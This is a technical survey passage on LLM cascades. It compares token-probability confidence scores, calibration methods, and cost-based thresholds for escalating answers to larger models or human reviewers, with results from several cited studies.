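King and colleagues' own method also uses a product, but of the probabilities of claims. A language model reads the record of the agent's work and breaks "the task succeeded" into smaller claims that must all be true, such as "the case has the right status" and "the employee was notified". It then estimates the probability of each claim, and the product of these probabilities is the confidence score.

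The choice between the product and the minimum comes up again here, with a clearer meaning. If the claims have probabilities $c_1, \dots, c_k$, the probability that all of them are true must satisfy

$$\max\left(0,\ 1-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-c_i)\right) \le P(\text{all true}) \le \min_i c_i.$$

The probability that every claim in a reasoning trace is true can be no higher than the probability of the weakest claim. It equals this minimum if all the other claims are certain to be true whenever the weakest one is, and it equals the product if the claims are independent. For five claims that each have a 0.95 probability of being true, the minimum is 0.95, the product is 0.77, and the lowest possible probability that all five are true is 0.75.

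King and colleagues compared ways of combining the same claim probabilities on 192 office workflows and 187 artificial software problems:

| Combination | Calibration error, office | AUROC, office | Calibration error, software | AUROC, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Minimum | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Geometric mean of all claims | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
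| Arithmetic mean | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

The product was much better calibrated than the minimum but slightly worse at ranking. Multiplying gives usable probabilities here because there are far fewer claims than tokens and each claim concerns whether the task succeeded. A cascade that only needs to rank cases could use the minimum instead. On the main benchmarks, the full method cost $0.04 to $0.07 per task with Qwen-3.8 27B. The method was far better calibrated than the same model's stated confidence, but it ranked cases about equally well on two benchmarks and worse on the software tasks.

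Both the product and the minimum depend heavily on the weakest claim being judged correctly. In one office task, the agent entered a status that the system rejected, then corrected it. The method recorded the rejected entry but missed the correction, and gave the claim about following the rules a probability of 0.10. The product for the whole task fell to 0.08, although the agent had completed it successfully.

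## How the choice of score changes a cascade

Most of the comparisons so far measured how well a score separates the first model's right answers from its wrong ones. The value of a cascade also depends on whether the second model can correct those wrong answers.

### Two AUROCs instead of one

Bouchard proved a formula that makes this precise. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the accuracies of the first and second models. $\text{AUROC}_1$ is the usual measure of how well the first model's score predicts whether that model is correct. $\text{AUROC}_2$ measures how well the same score predicts whether the second model is correct.

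To measure the value of a score, take the cascade's accuracy at some escalation rate, subtract the accuracy from escalating the same number of questions at random, and average this difference over all rates from 0 to 1. The result is

$$a_1(1-a_1)\left(\text{AUROC}_1-\tfrac12\right)-a_2(1-a_2)\left(\text{AUROC}_2-\tfrac12\right).$$

Each term is an AUROC minus one half, weighted by accuracy × (1 − accuracy). A score helps the cascade by predicting the first model's success and hurts it by predicting the second model's.

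The proof is short. Rank the questions by score from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), and call a question's rank $\rho$. The cascade escalates this question at every rate above $\rho$, which is a share $1-\rho$ of all rates. Random escalation sends it up half the time on average. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are 1 when the respective model is right and 0 when it is wrong, the question contributes

$$(u_2-u_1)\left(\tfrac12-\rho\right)$$

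to the average gain. This is zero whenever both models are right or both are wrong. Averaging over questions gives the covariance of $u_1$ with $\rho$ minus the covariance of $u_2$ with $\rho$. The mean rank of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by exactly $\text{AUROC}-\tfrac12$, and multiplying by $a(1-a)$ turns this difference into a covariance. (The proof assumes that no two questions have the same score.)

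Suppose the first model is right 60% of the time and the second 80%, so the weights are 0.24 and 0.16. Here are two invented scores:

| Score | AUROC, first model | AUROC, second model | Average gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.060 − 0.024 = 3.6 points |
| Y | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.072 − 0.048 = 2.4 points |

Score Y detects the first model's errors better, but its cascade performs worse because the second model gets more of the escalated questions wrong.

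The weights can matter more than the AUROCs. On SimpleQA, the cheapest model in Bouchard's experiment was right 4.4% of the time and the most accurate 38.2%, which gives weights of 0.042 and 0.236. A score with an AUROC of 0.55 for the most accurate model would need an AUROC of 0.78 for the cheapest just to match random escalation.

### The minimum against the geometric mean

Bouchard built cascades from eight models, ranging in price from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, and tested them on five benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), TriviaQA, MATH (competition problems), SimpleQA and LiveCodeBench (programming). Each benchmark had about 2,000 questions, except LiveCodeBench, which had 1,055.

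The experiment split each benchmark in half at random, 50 times. On one half, software tried every pair of models and every threshold and kept the most accurate cascade for each of 500 budgets. The other half supplied the test results. This table shows how many percentage points the cascades gained over the best single model within the same budget, averaged over budgets and splits:

| Benchmark | Minimum | Geometric mean | Difference |
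|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.50 | 3.88 | −0.38 |
| TriviaQA | 6.50 | 6.00 | +0.50 |
| MATH | 2.33 | 2.80 | −0.47 |
| SimpleQA | 7.08 | 7.73 | −0.65 |
| LiveCodeBench | 5.79 | 6.60 | −0.81 |

The minimum token probability did best only on TriviaQA. The two scores based on negentropy, the rescaled entropy measure, showed the same pattern. Averaging negentropy over all positions worked better than taking the lowest value on four benchmarks and worse on TriviaQA, by 5.72 to 6.38. The results therefore seem to reflect a general difference between averaging and taking the lowest value. The experiment didn't include the raw product.

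In the earlier code experiments, the minimum usually had the higher AUROC, but the geometric mean did better for OpenAI's models on Python. This may explain why the LiveCodeBench result differs, since the pair that most often gave the best cascade there started with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

All the differences are below one percentage point, while using a cascade instead of a single model gained between two and eight. Part of that larger gain has little to do with any score, because a cascade can use more of the budget. If one model costs $1 per thousand questions and the next costs $5, someone with a budget of $3 who can use only one model must leave $2 unspent. A cascade can spend that $2 on escalation. With average negentropy as the score, the two-model cascades outspent the single models by 35% to 60% of the budget, depending on the benchmark.

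### Good error detection, poor escalation

Bouchard also calculated both AUROCs for the cascades that the search selected:

| Benchmark | Score | AUROC, first model | AUROC, second model | Average gain over random (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Minimum | 0.776 | 0.674 | 2.33 |
| MMLU | Geometric mean | 0.786 | 0.665 | 2.37 |
| TriviaQA | Minimum | 0.764 | 0.640 | 3.11 |
| TriviaQA | Geometric mean | 0.747 | 0.637 | 2.83 |
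| MATH | Minimum | 0.685 | 0.676 | 0.26 |
| MATH | Geometric mean | 0.645 | 0.635 | 0.27 |
| SimpleQA | Minimum | 0.718 | 0.616 | 0.08 |
| SimpleQA | Geometric mean | 0.709 | 0.591 | 0.82 |
| LiveCodeBench | Minimum | 0.735 | 0.664 | 1.13 |
| LiveCodeBench | Geometric mean | 0.756 | 0.666 | 1.72 |

On MATH and SimpleQA, the minimum detected errors better than the product but produced a worse cascade. On SimpleQA, its average gain over random escalation was close to zero, so random escalation might have produced most of the 7.08-point gain over a single model. The search chose models separately for each score, so some of the differences may come from different pairs of models.

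On MATH, the two scores had almost the same gain over random escalation, yet the geometric mean's cascades were 0.47 points better. The formula applies to cascades with equal escalation rates, but the experiment compared cascades with equal budgets. The minimum tends to fall as answers get longer, so it may have escalated problems that need long answers, which cost more because providers charge by the token. The same budget would then have paid for fewer escalations. Bouchard didn't test this explanation.

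A more direct measure is how well a low score picks out the questions that only the second model gets right. The AUROC, averaged over many model pairs, was 0.77 for the minimum and 0.76 for the geometric mean on TriviaQA, but 0.45 and 0.48 on SimpleQA. On SimpleQA, the questions worth escalating tended to have slightly higher confidence scores than the rest. As on PopQA, the likely reason is that both models often lack the same obscure facts.

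### Scores that measure difficulty

To isolate this effect, Bouchard simulated scores that all had an AUROC of 0.9 for the model that produced them, far better than the real ones. Some depended only on whether that model was right, plus random noise. Others also depended on the question's difficulty, measured by the share of the other seven models that got it wrong. These are the average gains over random escalation for two-model cascades, in percentage points:

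| Benchmark | No difficulty signal | Half difficulty | As much difficulty as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| TriviaQA | 4.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| MATH | 2.9 | 1.3 | −0.7 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 0.7 | −1.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 5.3 | 2.5 | −0.1 |

Within each row, the scores were equally good at detecting the first model's errors. With enough shared difficulty, escalating by a score with an AUROC of 0.9 still did worse than escalating at random on three benchmarks.

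This could be a weakness of the raw product in mathematics, where longer solutions are more often wrong. If they are wrong because the problems are hard, the product may escalate many problems that the second model can't solve either. This is conjecture, since the experiment didn't test the product.

Adding a third model didn't help much with any of the real scores. With the minimum or the geometric mean, it changed accuracy by at most 0.13 points. It helped more with the simulated scores that had no difficulty signal, adding between 0.44 and 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. That gain disappeared as the simulated scores depended more on difficulty.

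Even a better score can't recover the cost of a first answer that the system discards. In another version of the paper, Bouchard tested a simple router, which chooses a model based only on the question, before any model answers. The router beat the best cascade on four of the five datasets.

### Training a score to predict the benefit

Four of the nine scores in Bouchard's experiment were learned. Two predict whether the first model is right. The other two predict the benefit of escalation, which is the second model's correctness minus the first's. For each target, one version uses five token-based scores as inputs and the other uses embeddings of the question and answer. These are the gains over the best single model, in percentage points:

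| Benchmark | Token scores, correctness | Token scores, benefit | Embeddings, correctness | Embeddings, benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.90 | 3.89 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| TriviaQA | 6.61 | 6.62 | 5.27 | 7.20 |
| MATH | 2.44 | 3.02 | 2.13 | 3.46 |
| SimpleQA | 7.45 | 7.79 | 6.18 | 7.60 |
| LiveCodeBench | 5.98 | 6.48 | 4.65 | 7.32 |

With token scores as inputs, predicting the benefit made no difference on MMLU and TriviaQA but helped on the three benchmarks where the cheapest model was right less than 20% of the time. This version beat the minimum on all five benchmarks and the geometric mean on four, though by no more than 0.06 points on two of those four. These gains are small given that both models must answer about a thousand training questions and someone must mark the answers.

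The embeddings made a bigger difference, sometimes for the worse. The version trained on the benefit had the largest gain of all nine scores on TriviaQA, MATH and LiveCodeBench, but the smallest on MMLU. On MATH, the version trained on correctness predicted the first model's errors better than the minimum did (AUROC 0.748 versus 0.685), but its cascades gained the least of all nine.

### Product and minimum in FLAN-T5 cascades

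Gupta and colleagues did include the product when they tested their FLAN-T5 Base and Large cascade on 17 datasets. They plotted quality against the escalation rate and measured the area under the curve, which is the average quality over all escalation rates. For random escalation, the area is the average quality of the two models. Subtracting this average from the area for a given score gives the quantity in Bouchard's formula.

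Here are five of the datasets. The task in MNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and TyDiQA contains questions in several languages. The baselines are calculated from the percentage changes that Gupta and colleagues report. Translation quality is the BLEURT score.

| Dataset | Random | Product | Minimum | Average | 0.8 quantile | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
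| TriviaQA | 0.084 | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.087 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| MNLI | 0.644 | 0.627 | 0.631 | 0.642 | 0.691 | 0.711 |
| TyDiQA, Swahili | 0.155 | 0.170 | 0.166 | 0.147 | 0.140 | 0.163 |
| German–French translation | 0.390 | 0.390 | 0.391 | 0.392 | 0.401 | 0.404 |
| French–English translation | 0.601 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.595 | 0.614 | 0.619 |

The product and the minimum gave almost the same results. Across the 17 datasets, the minimum did better on six, the product on three, and they tied on eight. The largest difference was 0.010. Most of the datasets have reference answers of fewer than five tokens, which limits how much the two scores can differ. But the two scores also tied in French–English translation, where the references average 35 tokens.

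The choice between the average and either the minimum or the product mattered more. The minimum beat the average on ten datasets, lost on four and tied on three. In French–English translation, the product did as well as the minimum despite its length bias, perhaps because many of the long outputs it escalated were the repetitive ones described earlier.

The product had the highest area of any score in the table on all three TyDiQA languages (Finnish, Indonesian and Swahili). The reference answers in those datasets average 10 to 14 tokens and vary widely in length, so length may have been informative there. The test sets are also small, with 499 to 782 questions each.

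No fixed quantile was best on every dataset. The 0.8 quantile, for example, was the best fixed score on MNLI and the worst on Swahili questions. The learned rule was more consistent. It was best or tied for best on ten of the 17 datasets and never more than 0.012 behind the best fixed score.

Gupta and colleagues also measured how well each score picked out the examples on which the larger model did better:

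| Dataset | Product | Average | Best quantile | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| MNLI | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| German–French translation | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

An AUROC of 0.31 means that the product was informative on TriviaQA but tended to rank answers in the wrong order. Escalating the answers with the highest products would have given an AUROC of 0.69, about as good as the learned rule.

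### One threshold for many tasks

Gupta and colleagues treated each dataset separately, but many deployed systems receive a mixture of tasks. In *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models*, Wang, Augenstein and colleagues (2024) tested scores on two mixtures, with Google's PaLM 2 Gecko as the small model and PaLM 2 Otter as the large one. One mixture was SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The other was translation between English and Chinese, Japanese or Russian.

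They compared the average log-probability, the total (equivalent to the product), the minimum, the maximum and two quantiles. The average worked best on both mixtures, and the 0.4 quantile was comparable. They had trained the small model for use in a cascade by ignoring training tokens that neither model could predict, so the ranking might have been specific to that method. But the minimum was also generally worse than the average with ordinary training.

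A likely reason is that the cascade had to use one threshold for every task in a mixture. If one language takes more tokens than another to express the same sentence, a cascade that uses the product will escalate translations into that language more often, whatever their quality. The minimum has a weaker form of the same problem. These differences are smaller within a single task. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

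They also found that a learned rule can fail. They trained a router on the token probabilities in order, padded with zeros to a length of 2,048. The router did about as well as the average on SuperGLUE but much worse on translation, in line with Gupta and colleagues' results for padded probabilities.

A similar problem arises when several small models answer each question and the system keeps the most confident answer. Differences in calibration can make the system systematically favor one model's answers. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025) corrects for this by subtracting each model's average score on training data from its scores and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose one model's scores average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and another's average 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.01. An answer scored 0.94 by the first model is one standard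 deviation above that model's average, and an answer scored 0.96 by the second is one below. After the correction, the system selects the first answer, although its raw score is lower.

### Why TriviaQA gives opposite results

On TriviaQA, the minimum token probability beat the geometric mean in Bouchard's cascades. In Gupta and colleagues' cascade, it did worse than both the average and random escalation. The studies' different baselines can't explain the conflicting results, because each study measured both of its scores against a single baseline.

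The models' accuracy might explain the difference between the two experiments. The random baseline of 0.084 means that the two FLAN-T5 models were right 8.4% of the time on average. In Bouchard's experiment, the cheapest model was right 57.9% of the time and the most accurate 83.0%. A model's weight depends on accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which rises until accuracy reaches 50% and then falls. The stronger model therefore has the larger weight when both models are usually wrong, but the weaker model does when both are usually right.

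Suppose the FLAN-T5 models were right 5% and 12% of the time, and a score mainly measured difficulty, so that it had the same AUROC for both models. Bouchard's formula then gives:

| AUROC for both models | Gain with accuracies of 5% and 12% | Gain with accuracies of 57.9% and 83.0% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −1.2 points | +2.1 points |
| 0.8 | −1.7 points | +3.1 points |

A better measure of difficulty would make the weak cascade worse and the strong cascade better. If the minimum measures difficulty better than the average does, it would do worse than the average in one study and better in the other. The predicted loss at an AUROC of 0.7 is also close to the actual loss, which was 1.1 points below random for both the minimum and the product. This explanation is conjecture. The separate accuracies of 5% and 12% are invented, and real scores wouldn't have exactly the same AUROC for both models.

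The prompts may also have contributed. Gupta and colleagues included two worked examples in each prompt, which encourages short answers in a fixed style. Newer chat models may add words around the answer, and Bouchard's grading ignored capitals, punctuation, articles and spacing but otherwise required an exact match. Any extra words would make a correct answer count as wrong. They would also tend to lower the minimum token probability, which would make the minimum look better at detecting errors.

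Finally, Bouchard could choose from 28 pairs of models and avoid thresholds that did badly on the selection half. Gupta and colleagues used one fixed pair and averaged over every escalation rate, including rates that no sensible operator would choose. Comparing the minimum, the product and the average on the same pairs and prompts would separate these explanations, especially if the pairs included both weak and strong models.

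## Setting the threshold and escalating to a person

A cascade also needs a threshold, and a value that suits one score is usually wrong for another. For example, a 60-token answer with a product of 0.5 has a geometric mean of 0.99, so its typical token was almost certain. If the minimum is 0.5 instead, the least likely token had a probability of 0.5, and the other 59 could have had any probability from 0.5 to 1.

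The SQL experiment by Ramachandran and Sarawagi shows how far raw scores can be from probabilities. These are the calibration errors with token probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B, before and after isotonic regression:

| Score | Spider, raw | Spider, rescaled | BIRD, raw | BIRD, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.682 | 0.110 | 0.310 | 0.077 |
| Minimum | 0.671 | 0.130 | 0.291 | 0.076 |
| Geometric mean | 0.271 | 0.136 | 0.198 | 0.063 |
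| Arithmetic mean | 0.064 | 0.141 | 0.460 | 0.076 |

About 68% of the queries were correct on Spider and 31% on BIRD. The product's raw errors almost equal these success rates, so nearly every query must have had a product close to zero. The minimum was little better. With a threshold of 0.5, either score would have escalated almost every query. The arithmetic mean looks well calibrated on Spider, probably only because its values happened to be near the success rate there. On the harder BIRD questions, its error was 0.46.

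### Turning a score into a probability

Setting a threshold starts with past answers:

1. Collect the first model's answers to questions like those the cascade will handle, and have someone mark them right or wrong.
2. Calculate the score of each answer.
3. Fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities of being right.
4. Choose the threshold from an escalation budget, a limit on errors, or the costs of errors and reviews.
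5. Test the result on marked answers that played no part in steps 3 and 4.

Platt scaling is one way to do step 3. If $s$ is the score, the estimated probability of a right answer is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}},$$

where software picks $a$ and $b$ to make the observed marks as likely as possible. Suppose the fit for the minimum gives $a = 6$ and $b = -1$. A minimum of 0.40 then becomes a probability of 0.80, and a minimum of 0.10 becomes 0.40.

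Isotonic regression requires only that the fitted probability never falls as the score rises. Suppose five answers, from lowest score to highest, were wrong, right, wrong, right and right. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and assigns each the average of the two. The fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. With so few answers, the probabilities at both ends are far too extreme, and Platt scaling is usually safer when labels are scarce.

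Platt scaling works poorly when the scores crowd together, so Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, stretch the crowded end of the scale before applying it. For high probabilities, one such transformation is $-\ln(1-s)$, which turns 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9. Across ten models and six benchmarks, their transformations reduced calibration error by 28% on average. The product's values crowd near zero instead, and taking the logarithm spreads them out.

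Either curve changes what the score means but not how it ranks the answers. In the Platt example, escalating every answer with a probability below 0.80 is the same as escalating every answer with a minimum below 0.40. Step 3 is therefore optional for an escalation budget or an error limit. To escalate 20% of questions, one can sort 1,000 past answers by raw score and put the threshold just above the 200th lowest. Tied scores can make a target rate impossible to reach. Zellinger and Thomson found that GPT-4o mini's confidence was exactly 1 for 45.7% of its answers to exam questions from MMLU. A threshold escalates either all of those tied answers or none of them, so no threshold could escalate 70% of the questions.

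To meet an error limit, one lowers the threshold until going any lower would push the error rate among returned answers above the limit. The limit applies to the average, so with a 5% limit, some answers just above the threshold might still have a 20% chance of being wrong.

### The cost rule

If the costs are known, Chow's rule gives the threshold. Let $c_e$ be the cost of a wrong answer and $c_r$ the cost of a review, and assume that a review always produces the right answer. The cost of refusing, as a fraction of the cost of an error, is then $c_r/c_e$, so escalating an answer that is right with probability $p$ is cheaper when

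$$1-p > \frac{c_r}{c_e}.$$

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that $1 - c_r/c_e$ is the only threshold that minimises expected cost when the probabilities are calibrated.

Suppose a reviewer paid $60 an hour needs four minutes per answer, so a review costs $4, and a wrong answer costs $50 to fix. The ratio of review cost to error cost is 0.08, so the system should escalate any answer with less than a 0.92 chance of being right. Returning an answer with a 0.95 chance costs $2.50 on average, which is less than a review. Returning one with a 0.85 chance costs $7.50 on average, so it should go to the reviewer. With the Platt curve above, a 0.92 chance corresponds to a minimum token probability of about 0.57.

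*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) calculates the cost of a review in the same way for content moderation, multiplying review time by hourly pay, and chooses its threshold on held-out examples. With enough marked answers, trying every threshold and adding up the costs works without calibrated probabilities. The cost of an error is usually harder to estimate than the cost of a review. If an error cost $100 instead of $50, the threshold would rise from 0.92 to 0.96.

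Poor calibration shifts the effective threshold without anyone noticing. If every probability is 0.05 too high, an answer that just meets a threshold of 0.92 has only a 0.87 chance of being right. In the example, accepting that answer costs $6.50 on average, compared with $4 for a review.

Leaving the decision to the model is riskier still, because a model can misapply a threshold that software would apply exactly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, then asked each to act on it or escalate. GPT-5-mini switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting at an accuracy of about 53%, while four others switched only above 91%. When the researchers stated in the prompt that an error cost four times as much as a review, which puts the best threshold at 75%, GPT-5-mini made the cheaper choice 87% of the time even with extra reasoning.

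### Reviewers who make mistakes

The simple rule assumes a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer is right with probability $a$ and all errors cost the same, escalating costs $c_r + (1-a)c_e$ on average, and the rule becomes

$$1-p > \frac{c_r}{c_e} + (1-a).$$

If the reviewer is right 97% of the time, the example's threshold falls from 0.92 to 0.89. When the second stage is a stronger model, $a$ also depends on the question, because the stronger model often fails on the same hard questions as the first.

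Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, account for reviewer mistakes and for some errors being worse than others. Their classifier uses weather and river data to predict whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. They treat a missed warm day as 100 times as bad as having to review a prediction, and a false alarm as three times as bad. If the reviewer is never wrong, a prediction that the water is safe should go to review when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, and a prediction that it is too warm when that chance exceeds 33%. A cascade that writes text may also need different thresholds for different answers, such as telling a customer that a payment went through and telling them that it failed.

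They also show that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the escalated cases. This break-even point was 93% in one test, so a reviewer with an accuracy of 90% would have lowered the system's overall accuracy. (Review could still save money if it prevented the expensive errors.)

A threshold as low as 1% is very hard to apply accurately. Yu and colleagues trained a model to estimate the chance of error from several signals, and its AUROC was 0.889, compared with 0.869 for the classifier's own confidence. But the model sent 44% of days to review, while the rule based on confidence sent 31%, and it used 0.567 review units a day, compared with 0.416 for the rule. The training data contained only about 100 errors, which is little evidence for telling a 0.5% risk from a 2% one.

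Reviewers may also have too little time to check every answer that the cost rule would escalate. Yu and colleagues prove that a fixed number of reviews should go to the cases with the largest expected saving. An answer with a 10% chance of a $500 error should come before one with a 40% chance of a $20 error, even though the first has a higher confidence score. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes the same argument and adds that some errors are easier to fix than others. In its test with a 20% review budget, however, this fuller ranking nearly tied with a ranking by risk alone on one of the two measures of harm.

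### A threshold on the minimum

Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2023), in *Did You Mean...?*, used the minimum token probability to stop a digital assistant from running programs that were likely to be wrong. They tried every threshold from 0 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01 on a validation set. A threshold of 0.40 gave the best F1, which balances the share of executed programs that are correct against the share of correct programs that the system executes.

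Refusing outright is frustrating for the user, so they also tested a gentler option. A second model describes the program in plain English, and the user confirms or rejects the description. The system can then run the original program or parse the confirmed description afresh. They tested this on 100 programs with minimum scores below 0.6, with crowd workers standing in for users:

| Rule | Programs run | Wrong | Right |
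|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 100 | 67 | 33 |
| Run if the minimum is at least 0.40 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Run if the user confirms | 68 | 37 | 31 |
| Run the re-parsed description if the user confirms | 68 | 28 | 40 |

The threshold prevented 76% of the wrong programs from running, but it also blocked about half of the right ones. Confirmation with re-parsing ran more than twice as many programs, including 12 more wrong ones. That may be acceptable for playing a song, but the plain threshold would be better for moving a robot arm. A higher threshold might be better still, since half of the programs that passed this one were wrong.

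The 32% figure reflects how Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme chose their sample, not normal use. They drew ten programs from each of ten equal score ranges between 0 and 0.6, so about a third were bound to score above 0.40. Most programs from their parser score far higher than 0.6 and would run without any question.

The confirmations also show that reviewers can be unreliable. The crowd workers accepted 31 of the 33 right programs but also 37 of the 67 wrong ones, partly because the plain-English descriptions could hide small differences between programs. In a separate test, having people choose from up to ten descriptions was no better. Their choices corrected five wrong programs but made four right ones wrong.

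The minimum comes from a particular token, so the system can also ask a person about that token alone. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme simulated an expert annotator by replacing each low-confidence token with the correct one, and accuracy rose substantially after a few questions. The simulated expert never made a mistake, so real gains would be smaller.

### Choosing a threshold from 100 labels

Marking answers is expensive, but a threshold chosen from a small marked sample may look safe by luck. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, using a cascade that decides which of two responses is better. The first stage, JEV, is a cheap hosted service that returns a probability for each verdict and writes no text, so there are no token probabilities to combine. Uncertain cases go to GPT-6.

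They wanted the cheapest threshold at which the cascade was at most two percentage points less accurate than GPT-6 alone. For each labelled pair, let $d$ be 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only GPT-6 is right, and 0 otherwise. The obvious rule accepts a threshold if the average $\bar d$ is at least −0.02. A more cautious rule requires

$$\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n} \ge -0.02,$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of $d$ and $n$ is the number of labelled pairs. If the cascade loses two pairs out of 100 and gains none, $\bar d$ is exactly −0.02, which satisfies the obvious rule. The left side of the cautious rule is −0.043, so that threshold fails.

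Li and colleagues compared the rules by drawing 96 labelled pairs at random, choosing a threshold and testing it on the remaining pairs, 2,000 times over. The pairs came from an easy benchmark and a hard one:

| Rule | Draws with a loss above 2 points | Median escalation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average, one threshold | 44.0% | 6% |
| Cautious, one threshold | 5.2% | 32% |
| Average, one threshold per benchmark | 11.8% | 12% |
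| Cautious, one threshold per benchmark | 0.6% | 20% |

Even with 384 labels, the obvious rule with a single threshold lost more than two points in half of the draws, because it always picks the cheapest threshold that seems to meet the limit. The cautious rule makes no allowance for uncertainty when the cascade and GPT-6 agree on every labelled pair, because $s_d$ is then zero. Yet a true loss rate of 3% would produce no losses in 100 pairs about 5% of the time.

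In a live test on two new sets of questions, with 100 labels for each, the cautious rule chose strict thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. On 570 further pairs, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, compared with 76.1% for JEV alone. The cascade escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of GPT-6's fee, which is reasonable when the first stage is that weak.

Rescaling from few labels was less reliable. Li and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which uses one number to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. They fitted that number on 32 or 64 judgements per task. On new data, the probabilities improved for one task and got worse for two. A small sample may therefore be enough to choose a cautious threshold directly, but not to trust a probability of 0.92 in the cost rule.

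### When one threshold is too few

Setting a separate threshold for each of the two benchmarks was safer and cheaper under the cautious rule. Using a separate curve for each group can also change how answers rank, since the same raw score may map to 0.7 in one group and 0.9 in another.

Ramachandran and Sarawagi tested this with SQL databases. They rescaled the product with a curve fitted either on other databases or on labelled queries from the same one, using token probabilities from Llama 3.1 70B. The system returned queries that scored above a threshold:

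| Benchmark and threshold | Curve fitted on | Returned queries that were right | Right queries returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, 0.9 | Other databases | 90.4% | 41.0% |
| Spider, 0.9 | Same database | 86.1% | 57.3% |
| Spider, 0.8 | Other databases | 82.8% | 66.7% |
| Spider, 0.8 | Same database | 84.4% | 66.2% |
| BIRD, 0.9 | Other databases | 72.8% | 2.8% |
| BIRD, 0.9 | Same database | 65.1% | 8.7% |

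At 0.9, the local curves returned more correct queries, but a larger share of the queries they returned were wrong. At 0.8 on Spider, the two methods were almost equal. On BIRD, even the local curves sent more than 90% of correct queries to review, and a third of the queries they returned were wrong.

Results vary widely between databases, which the averages don't show. With the shared curve and a threshold of 0.9, all the returned queries were correct on a database about orchestras, but only 73% were correct on one about countries. With local curves, the share of correct queries that were returned rose from 31% to 90% on the orchestra database and fell from 50% to 10% on the country database. Spider has only about 50 questions per database, so some of these changes may be noise.

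The kind of output can matter as much as its source. *Improving Cascade Routing for Structured Attribute Generation with Heterogeneous Confidence* (Mansoori, Scarinci and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade at Amazon that fills in product details such as colour or weight. The small model either gives a value or abstains to indicate that no valid value applies. The model's average log-probability detected wrong values slightly better than wrong abstentions, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.72. Its abstentions were right 88% of the time, so escalating them offered little benefit.

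Values also differed among themselves. A threshold of −0.05 on the average log-probability, which is a geometric mean of 0.95, would escalate 14.5% of yes-or-no values but 48.3% of free-text ones. Mansoori and colleagues therefore gave each family of attributes its own threshold, set to escalate about 20% of that family's values. The thresholds ranged from a geometric mean of 0.98 for yes-or-no values to 0.87 for free text. They tested the policies on about 408,000 examples:

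| Policy | Escalated | Values given that were right | Right values found | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0% | 79.1% | 90.2% | 1.0 |
| One threshold for everything | 28.4% | 81.2% | 84.8% | 6.3 |
| One threshold for values, abstentions kept | 26.4% | 81.7% | 84.7% | 6.0 |
| One threshold per family, abstentions kept | 19.3% | 81.5% | 86.2% | 4.6 |
| Large model alone | 100% | 75.5% | 67.7% | 19.8 |

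Separate thresholds gave nearly the same precision with fewer escalations. But the single threshold wasn't tested at a 19% escalation rate, so some of that reduction may not depend on separating the thresholds. Every cascade found fewer correct values than the small model alone, because the large model abstained more often.

If errors and reviews cost the same in every family and reviewers are equally reliable, the cost rule sets the threshold at the same chance of error in each. Families with more doubtful values should then have more values escalated, so escalating the same share of every family isn't necessarily the best policy.

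Answer length needs the same check, because a single threshold on the minimum token probability escalates a larger share of correct answers when they are long. An operator can sort past answers into a few length bands and compare the escalation rate, the error rate among returned answers, and the error rate just above the threshold in each band. If answers just above the threshold are wrong 20% of the time in the short band and 4% in the long one, reviewing more short answers and fewer long ones would catch more errors for the same effort.

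The bands should be compared within one task. In Li and colleagues' pooled data, longer items looked harder for JEV mainly because the harder benchmarks had longer items. JEV's accuracy relative to GPT-6 hardly changed with length on the easy benchmark, but on the hard one JEV trailed GPT-6 by 11 points on the shortest third of items and 22 on the longest third.

### Cascades that end with a person

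Many systems escalate from a small model to a large one and then to a person, so they need at least two thresholds. Setting them one at a time on the same sample is a mistake, because the large model only receives the harder questions that the small one escalates, and Zellinger and Thomson point out that its error rate is higher on those than overall. They model how the confidences of successive models vary together, which takes about 300 labelled examples, and choose all the thresholds at once to minimise errors plus a weighted cost. For cascades of three or more models, this improved the overall balance of cost and error by only 1.9% on average compared with trying a grid of thresholds.

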